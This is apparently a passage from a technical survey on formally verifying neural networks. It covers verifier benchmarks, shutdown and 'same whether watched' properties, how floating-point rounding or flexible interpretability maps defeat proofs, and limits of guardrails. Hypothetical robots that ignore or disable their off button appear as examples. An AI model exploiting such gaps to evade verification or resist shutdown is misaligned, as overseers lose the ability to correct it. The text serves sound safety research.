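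Each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of combinations can double with every ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends a standard method for solving linear constraints so that it splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. The paper applies this method to the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and therefore up to 2^300 combinations. Checking took from seconds to days, depending on the property.

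They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then relu(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 0 when the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is true and 1 when it is false. For inputs between 0 and 1, relu(*x*) − relu(2*x* − 1) is 0 only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. A network that adds up such terms can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

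### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition compares verifiers on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, and the table shows some of the networks from that competition.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's flight is stable |
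| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about single advisories |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | Small changes to an image don't change its label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | up to 3.8 million | The same |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that looked for counterexamples and then computed bounds without splitting solved 1,551 problems but proved only 544 properties, so the more elaborate methods evidently matter most for proofs.

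The 94 per cent success rate is weak evidence about arbitrary networks, because problem designers often simplify networks to give verifiers a chance of succeeding. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that these networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained with DReST have 8 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

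Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the competition's fourth-place tool, and one for the winner. The competition therefore includes logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks by the method used in the NP-completeness proof.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and yet differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. For readings between 0 and 2, the robot's speed is also

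*g*(*x*) = 1 − relu(1 − *x*)

Here the ReLU's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1, and so is the speed. Interval arithmetic proves the specification without linear bounds or splitting. Developers can use training to favour networks like *g* over networks like *f*.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, MTL-IBP, in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. For each training image, it calculates two losses. One uses the most damaging small change to the image that a quick search can find, which may understate the worst case. The other uses interval bounds over all small changes, which usually overstate it. Training minimises a weighted average of the two. More weight on the interval bounds makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

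Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Images | Largest change to each pixel value | Network | Correct on the original image | Correct, with proof for all changes | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
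| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones, which label well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A low proof rate doesn't always mean a less robust network. If every unanswered case were safe, the wide network's rate would be 74.6 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the standard one.

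Each of these proofs covers one picture and the inputs close to it. A developer could add another property to the loss, such as "stop whenever the button is pressed", but only if that property can be written as a condition on the network's numbers.

### From single decisions to unlimited time

To prove that a train stops before the end of the track, the verifier has to consider not just one decision but the closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. Most closed-loop tools calculate which states the system could reach over a limited time. Their bounds get looser as errors accumulate, so a guarantee may cover only seconds. Bak and Tran avoided this for ACAS Xu by rounding the networks' inputs to a grid.

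Teuber and colleagues instead reuse a safety proof for a control envelope, a symbolic controller that permits a range of actions. The proof establishes that the envelope is safe for unlimited time. It is written in differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs that interact with continuously changing quantities such as speed. It relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves. An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. The remaining task is to prove that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state where the invariant holds.

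The train from the discussion of shields shows what this involves. It brakes or accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and decides at least once a second. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so the invariant is that at least this distance remains. The envelope permits acceleration only if the remaining distance is at least *v*²/2 + 2*v* + 1. The condition on the network is therefore:

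if *v*²/2 ≤ remaining distance < *v*²/2 + 2*v* + 1, then brake

At 20 metres per second, the network must brake whenever between 200 and 241 metres remain. Its behaviour below 200 metres doesn't matter, because a train that obeys the condition is never that close at that speed. A shield would apply the same test at every decision, whereas the verifier checks all the states in advance. If the proof succeeds, the developer can leave out the shield and keep the guarantee for a journey of any length.

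The condition here contains *v*², but network verifiers normally accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program, Mosaic, that replaces nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, gives the resulting pieces to an ordinary verifier, and then checks any apparent violations exactly. It can also list all the regions where the network breaks the condition, which helps a developer retrain the network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

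Teuber and colleagues used Mosaic to list every unsafe region in the vertical collision avoidance scenarios where verification failed. Approximation errors prevented other closed-loop tools from giving unlimited guarantees. As with a shield, the guarantee depends on the model.

### Shutdown as a formula

For a small controller, part of corrigibility fits this approach well. If one of the robot's inputs is 1 when the supervisor presses the button, the first shutdown condition becomes "whenever this input is 1, the output is stop". A verifier could check it for every combination of the other inputs.

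Even "acts the same whether or not anyone is watching" can be written as a formula if a single input encodes whether the robot's supervisor is present. The verifier gives two copies of the network inputs that differ only in that number and tries to prove that their outputs agree. The standard language for network specifications could not express properties that use a network more than once until a new version came out in 2026.

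No verifier, however powerful, can prove that a language model is corrigible without a formula for corrigibility over the model's inputs and outputs, and researchers have not agreed on one. A shutdown request is hard to specify as an input because people can phrase it in countless ways, and a text that looks like a request may be a quotation or a forgery. The output is hard to specify too, because whether a command interferes with shutdown depends on what the computer does with it.

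The competition's safeNLP problems show what researchers can do with sentences so far. They concern questions such as whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and used the language model Sentence-BERT to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier tries to prove that a small network of about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly.

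Someone could do the same for shutdown requests, but the proof would not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or show whether Sentence-BERT had placed a sentence sensibly. It would show only that the small network recognises a request, not that the main model obeys it. The designers suggest using such verified networks as filters for larger systems, which seems realistic.

### When rounding defeats the proof

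A proof about real numbers can be wrong about the computer that runs the network. Suppose the robot's stop signal is

*s* = relu(*b* + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

where *b* is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, *s* equals *b*, so a verifier can prove that pressing the button sends the signal. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the signal is always 0 and the robot never stops.

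Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a proof of robustness can fail without them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard adjusted images until an exact verifier could only just prove that trained networks' labels for them were robust. They then found small changes to those images that altered the labels, despite the proofs, when the networks ran on a computer.

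Some later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they still bound the output that exact arithmetic would give, not the output that a particular machine computes. In 2025, Szász and colleagues built networks whose outputs depend on the hardware, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

The competition has faced the same problem. Its earlier rules allowed counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

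Proving a stricter limit than the specification requires solves most of the rounding problem for ordinary networks. Without rounding error, the robot's speed never exceeds 1, and the specification allows 1.5, so rounding would have to add more than 0.5 to violate it. If a verifier proves the limit of 1, and the rounding error on the actual hardware is proved to be at most 0.5, then the deployed network meets the specification.

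### Undecidability and the NIST proof

Nayebi proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can decide, for every possible hacked agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve for all programs. An agent could run any program one step at a time and violate corrigibility only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could therefore solve the halting problem.

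This difficulty disappears over a fixed number of steps, where Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can certify safety in a reasonable time. The undecidability result also concerns arbitrary agents, whereas developers can choose agents that are easy to analyse. The train, for example, has an unlimited future, but its invariant makes a proof possible. Properties of a single decision by a network with fixed weights and fixed-size inputs are always decidable in principle, though checking them may take too long.

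*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail that decides which programs an AI may run on a computer. It proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow all the others, if "dangerous" depends on what a program does. The title overstates the result, because a guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, for example by refusing anything it cannot prove safe.

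The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced another limit in June, describing a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given set of rules. Apostol Vassilev of NIST had set out the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The argument concerns a checker that tests proofs of statements about the prompts a policy forbids.

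The checker can never confirm a true statement of the form "no program shorter than a million bits prints this prompt". Such statements are true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many short programs. If the checker could confirm one, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof of such a statement, then print the prompt in question. That program would need far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the statement.

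Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails does not seem to follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. For instance, a filter that blocks everything lets no harmful prompt through. The theorem also does not address whether someone can verify a property of a network's weights. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules, is sensible with or without the theorem.

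### What cheap proofs change

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and the proof is 13 million lines long (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic reported proofs about 123 software libraries. Those proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

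Those proofs began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see if any crash it. Claude proved that no input could. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs run to about 750,000 lines for each starting point, which would have been far too expensive for people to write.

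Proofs about learned weights are harder than proofs about code. "Never crashes" means much the same thing for every program, and the fuzz tests already expressed it in code, but "accepts correction" has no ready-made definition. Code also usually works for a reason its programmer could explain, such as a check that an index stays inside a list, and a proof can follow that reason one function at a time. A network's weights come with no explanation, so a verifier has to rely on bounds and case splits.

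The network may also lack the property. When a proof about code fails because of a bug, a programmer can usually correct a few lines and try again, but a network that gives the wrong answer for some inputs needs more training, which changes many weights at once and can break properties that held before.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues, like Ammann, that making proofs easier to produce moves the bottleneck to specifications and assumptions. A test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, shows how much it matters which software the proof covers. Fuzzing exposed a memory bug in the supporting software of Lean, the proof language (*who watches the watchers*, kirancodes.me). The application code itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to the result quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026).

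AI could still help with several parts of the problem, such as writing the proofs about control envelopes that Teuber and colleagues need, or proving how much rounding error the code that runs a network can introduce. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux process down to its machine code, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being correct. Such a proof about the code that runs a network would help close the gap between exact arithmetic and the deployed machine. It would not show that the network is safe, because the same code can run both a robot that obeys its off button and a robot that cuts the button's wire.

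AI can also write better verifiers. Two researchers used Claude to create Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Users would not have to trust such a tool if it produced a proof that a simpler program could check. The organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant.

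## Can one show that a network implements the symbolic model?

Researchers have no agreed formula for corrigibility that a verifier could check on a network. One could instead prove the property for a program whose variables have known meanings, and then show that the network computes the same function. If the two give the same output for every input, every property of the program's outputs also holds for the network's. Secrecy properties carry over too, because an exact match keeps all of the program's runs, whereas refinement can remove some.

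Comparing outputs is not enough, because nobody can test every input to a large network, and matching outputs don't show that the network and the symbolic model compute them in the same way. How they compute them matters for a property such as "does not act in order to influence the button". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms, therefore compare internal computations as well.

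### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction defines when a detailed system implements a simpler one. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set it out for causal models in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) as a common foundation for many ways of interpreting networks. The definition requires a map from the network's activations (the numbers its units compute for a given input) to the symbolic model's variables. Changing an activation must then affect the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the symbolic model's output.

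Suppose a program adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* in two steps, first computing *p* = *a* + *b* and then *p* + *c*. Network A has one unit that computes *a* + *b* and another that passes on *c*. Network B has one unit that passes on *a* and another that computes *b* + *c*. Both networks output the sum of their two units, so both give the correct sum for every input.

A swap test distinguishes them. If we run the program on 1, 2, 3 but replace *p* with its value from a run on 4, 5, 7, then *p* is 9 instead of 3, and the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

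| System | Value taken from the run on 4, 5, 7 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Program | *p* = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network A | first unit = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network B | first unit = 4 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Network B | second unit = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

Network A implements the program. Network B doesn't implement it under any map, because once B has added *b* and *c*, its units no longer determine *a* + *b*.

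In a real network, a variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations so that a few coordinates encode only that variable. They swap those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back to ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's.

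### What a match proves

For single digits, the adding program has 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of inputs, so a computer can check every swap. A perfect result proves that *p* plays the same part in network A as in the program. For a warehouse robot, such a result could show that its choice of aisle depends only on the length of the route. The definition lets some activations go unused, so the robot might still calculate how each aisle affects the button, but that calculation would not influence its choice.

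For larger networks, researchers can only sample swaps, and a high score on a sample does not prove that the network handles rare inputs correctly. If the supervisor presses the button in 1 per cent of inputs, about 2 per cent of random pairs include a press. A network could fail all of those swaps and still score 98 per cent, so a network that scores 95 per cent may ignore the button completely. Even if a network scores perfectly, the sample may have missed rarer failures, as with the random tests of the reactor controller.

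### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic problem. They proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
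3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can contain the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. The map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select activations that produce that output.

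Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm's internal variable records the order of the two names. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but with a flexible enough map, even models with random weights reached 100 per cent on the swap test.

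This result weakens claims about why a network produces its outputs more than it weakens proofs about the outputs themselves. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, and where an experiment dropped that assumption, running the network without swaps would have revealed the wrong answers. But a developer who looked only at the swap score would conclude that an untrained network implements an algorithm. Even when the outputs are right, the score cannot establish that the robot chooses its aisle on the same basis as the program.

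### Restricting the map

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, the swap score in the names task rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a formal argument for using only linear maps. They also found that a flexible map trained on one set of names failed on new names, so testing on new data catches some false matches.

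A linear map could miss variables that a network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some small recurrent networks store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but it reports no known case of a non-linear representation carrying a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further restrictions, such as giving each variable a separate group of activations and swapping several variables at once. It concludes that these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

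Tests that use linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a network in which one direction in activation space distinguishes two kinds of input, while an unrelated direction changes the output. A linear map can link the two, so that swapping the value along the first direction also moves the activations along the second. The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the two kinds of input are far enough apart compared with the variation within each kind, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

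Their more realistic example is two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but none in 18 + 11 = 29, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. The researchers found a nearly rotational map that made such changes work. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use those dimensions to add.

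They also made Pythia-1B appear to follow a rule that English doesn't have, with singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be a network that registers the button and can stop, but never stops because of the button. A swap test could connect the two and make the robot appear to implement "stop if pressed". Swap tests therefore need at least two additional checks, one that the network follows the rule in ordinary runs and another that it no longer does when the supposed variable is deleted.

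### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used proof instead of sampling. They trained 151 small transformers (the kind of network behind language models), each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network copies what it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number.

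The researchers used this explanation to write 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights. An explanation shortens a proof by reducing the number of cases to check. For example, the researchers show that the network is right about a sequence of four numbers if it is right about certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, so the proof only has to check those. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

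| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to group cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the network's matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Same approximations, with cruder limits on their errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

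The networks are almost always right, so the lower figures reflect what the proofs leave unexplained. A proof has to assume that every unexplained part takes its worst possible value. If 100 unexplained contributions of ±0.1 are independent, their total is typically about 1, but a proof that includes no information about how they combine must allow for a total of 10. If the network's correct answer leads by 5, the network would be right in practice, but the proof could not establish that.

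The matrix that sets the attention strengths has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. One remedy they suggest is to reason about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but this would give up the guarantee.

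These proofs also concern average accuracy, so a network with a figure of 95.3 per cent could still fail on rare inputs. But the proof, unlike a sampled score, identifies inputs on which the network is certainly right. For a safety property, a developer could use the network on those inputs and a slower verified program on the rest.

### Larger models

A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter limit, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found both for small networks trained on a mathematical task. The main obstacle to going further was that people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate writing these proofs with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in all of a model's layers with one list of features.

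The proof follows the crosscoder's error through the model. If a layer can amplify an incoming error by a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer

If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit is 1.5 after four layers and 102 after ten. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful limit within single layers of one type but not for the whole model.

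Other researchers have used neural network verifiers to check explanations. A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to perform a particular task. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same image to a network and to a circuit taken from it, and use a verifier to try to prove that their outputs stay close for all small changes to the image. This succeeded on small vision models, whereas circuits found by standard sampling methods stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly extend observations about attention from one input to a region around it.

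Researchers usually interpret a language model through a stand-in, a network trained to imitate one layer using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how this can mislead a safety auditor. The stand-in's strongest features for one request concerned cultivating a pathogen, but after some words were replaced with synonyms, the strongest ones concerned workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far stand-ins for GPT-2's layers can depart from the model over a set of paraphrases. The gap grew in later layers, and direct attacks confirmed that this was not only because the bounds were loose.

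Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify reduced the proved gap by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of one-word substitutions. The verifier also had to treat each layer separately because it cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole model.

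### Extracting a program

If the network has already learned an algorithm, a developer can try to read a program out of it instead of proposing one and looking for a match. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state. Their method, MIPS, works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
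2. It simplifies the weights, mostly through changes that leave the network's behaviour the same.
3. It groups the internal states into clusters and labels them with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output, and writes them as Python code.

For binary addition, the internal states formed four clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The resulting program sets the next carry to 1 when the old carry and the two new digits add up to more than 1, as in school addition.

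MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The networks had learned all 62 perfectly, because the researchers had already discarded the tasks where they did not. Some failures came from noise that blurred the clusters, and others from networks that stored information as continuous quantities, for example when finding the most frequent number in a list.

The team then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof covers the program, not the network. The network had passed a test of 65,536 examples, but there are about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, and nothing guarantees its behaviour on longer ones. The proof applies fully if a developer deploys the program instead of the network, as with VIPER's decision trees.

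Extraction from language models is still approximate. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs to predict which parts of a text each attention head in a network focuses on. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these programs in models of up to 3 billion parameters raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. In one of the models, deleting those heads raised perplexity about as much, so some of them hardly mattered. The programs also predict only where a head focuses, and the network still does the rest of the calculation.

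*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates a whole transformer into a program with identical behaviour, provided one treats a rescaling step in each layer as linear. For small models trained on algorithmic tasks, the program often simplifies to a short, readable one.

The strongest proofs so far are in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which extracts controllers (graphs of states and transitions) from trained networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that eight of these controllers carry out their target algorithms, which include binary and decimal arithmetic, on inputs of any length. Each proof pairs the controller's states with phases of the algorithm, then shows that the pairing holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it.

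The evidence that the trained network implements the symbolic model is weaker than the proofs about the model. In one method, the evidence that the graph is complete is that it stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. In another, training pushes the probabilities of alternative transitions down to about one in ten million or lower, but never to exactly zero. Running the extracted controller instead of the network avoids both problems.
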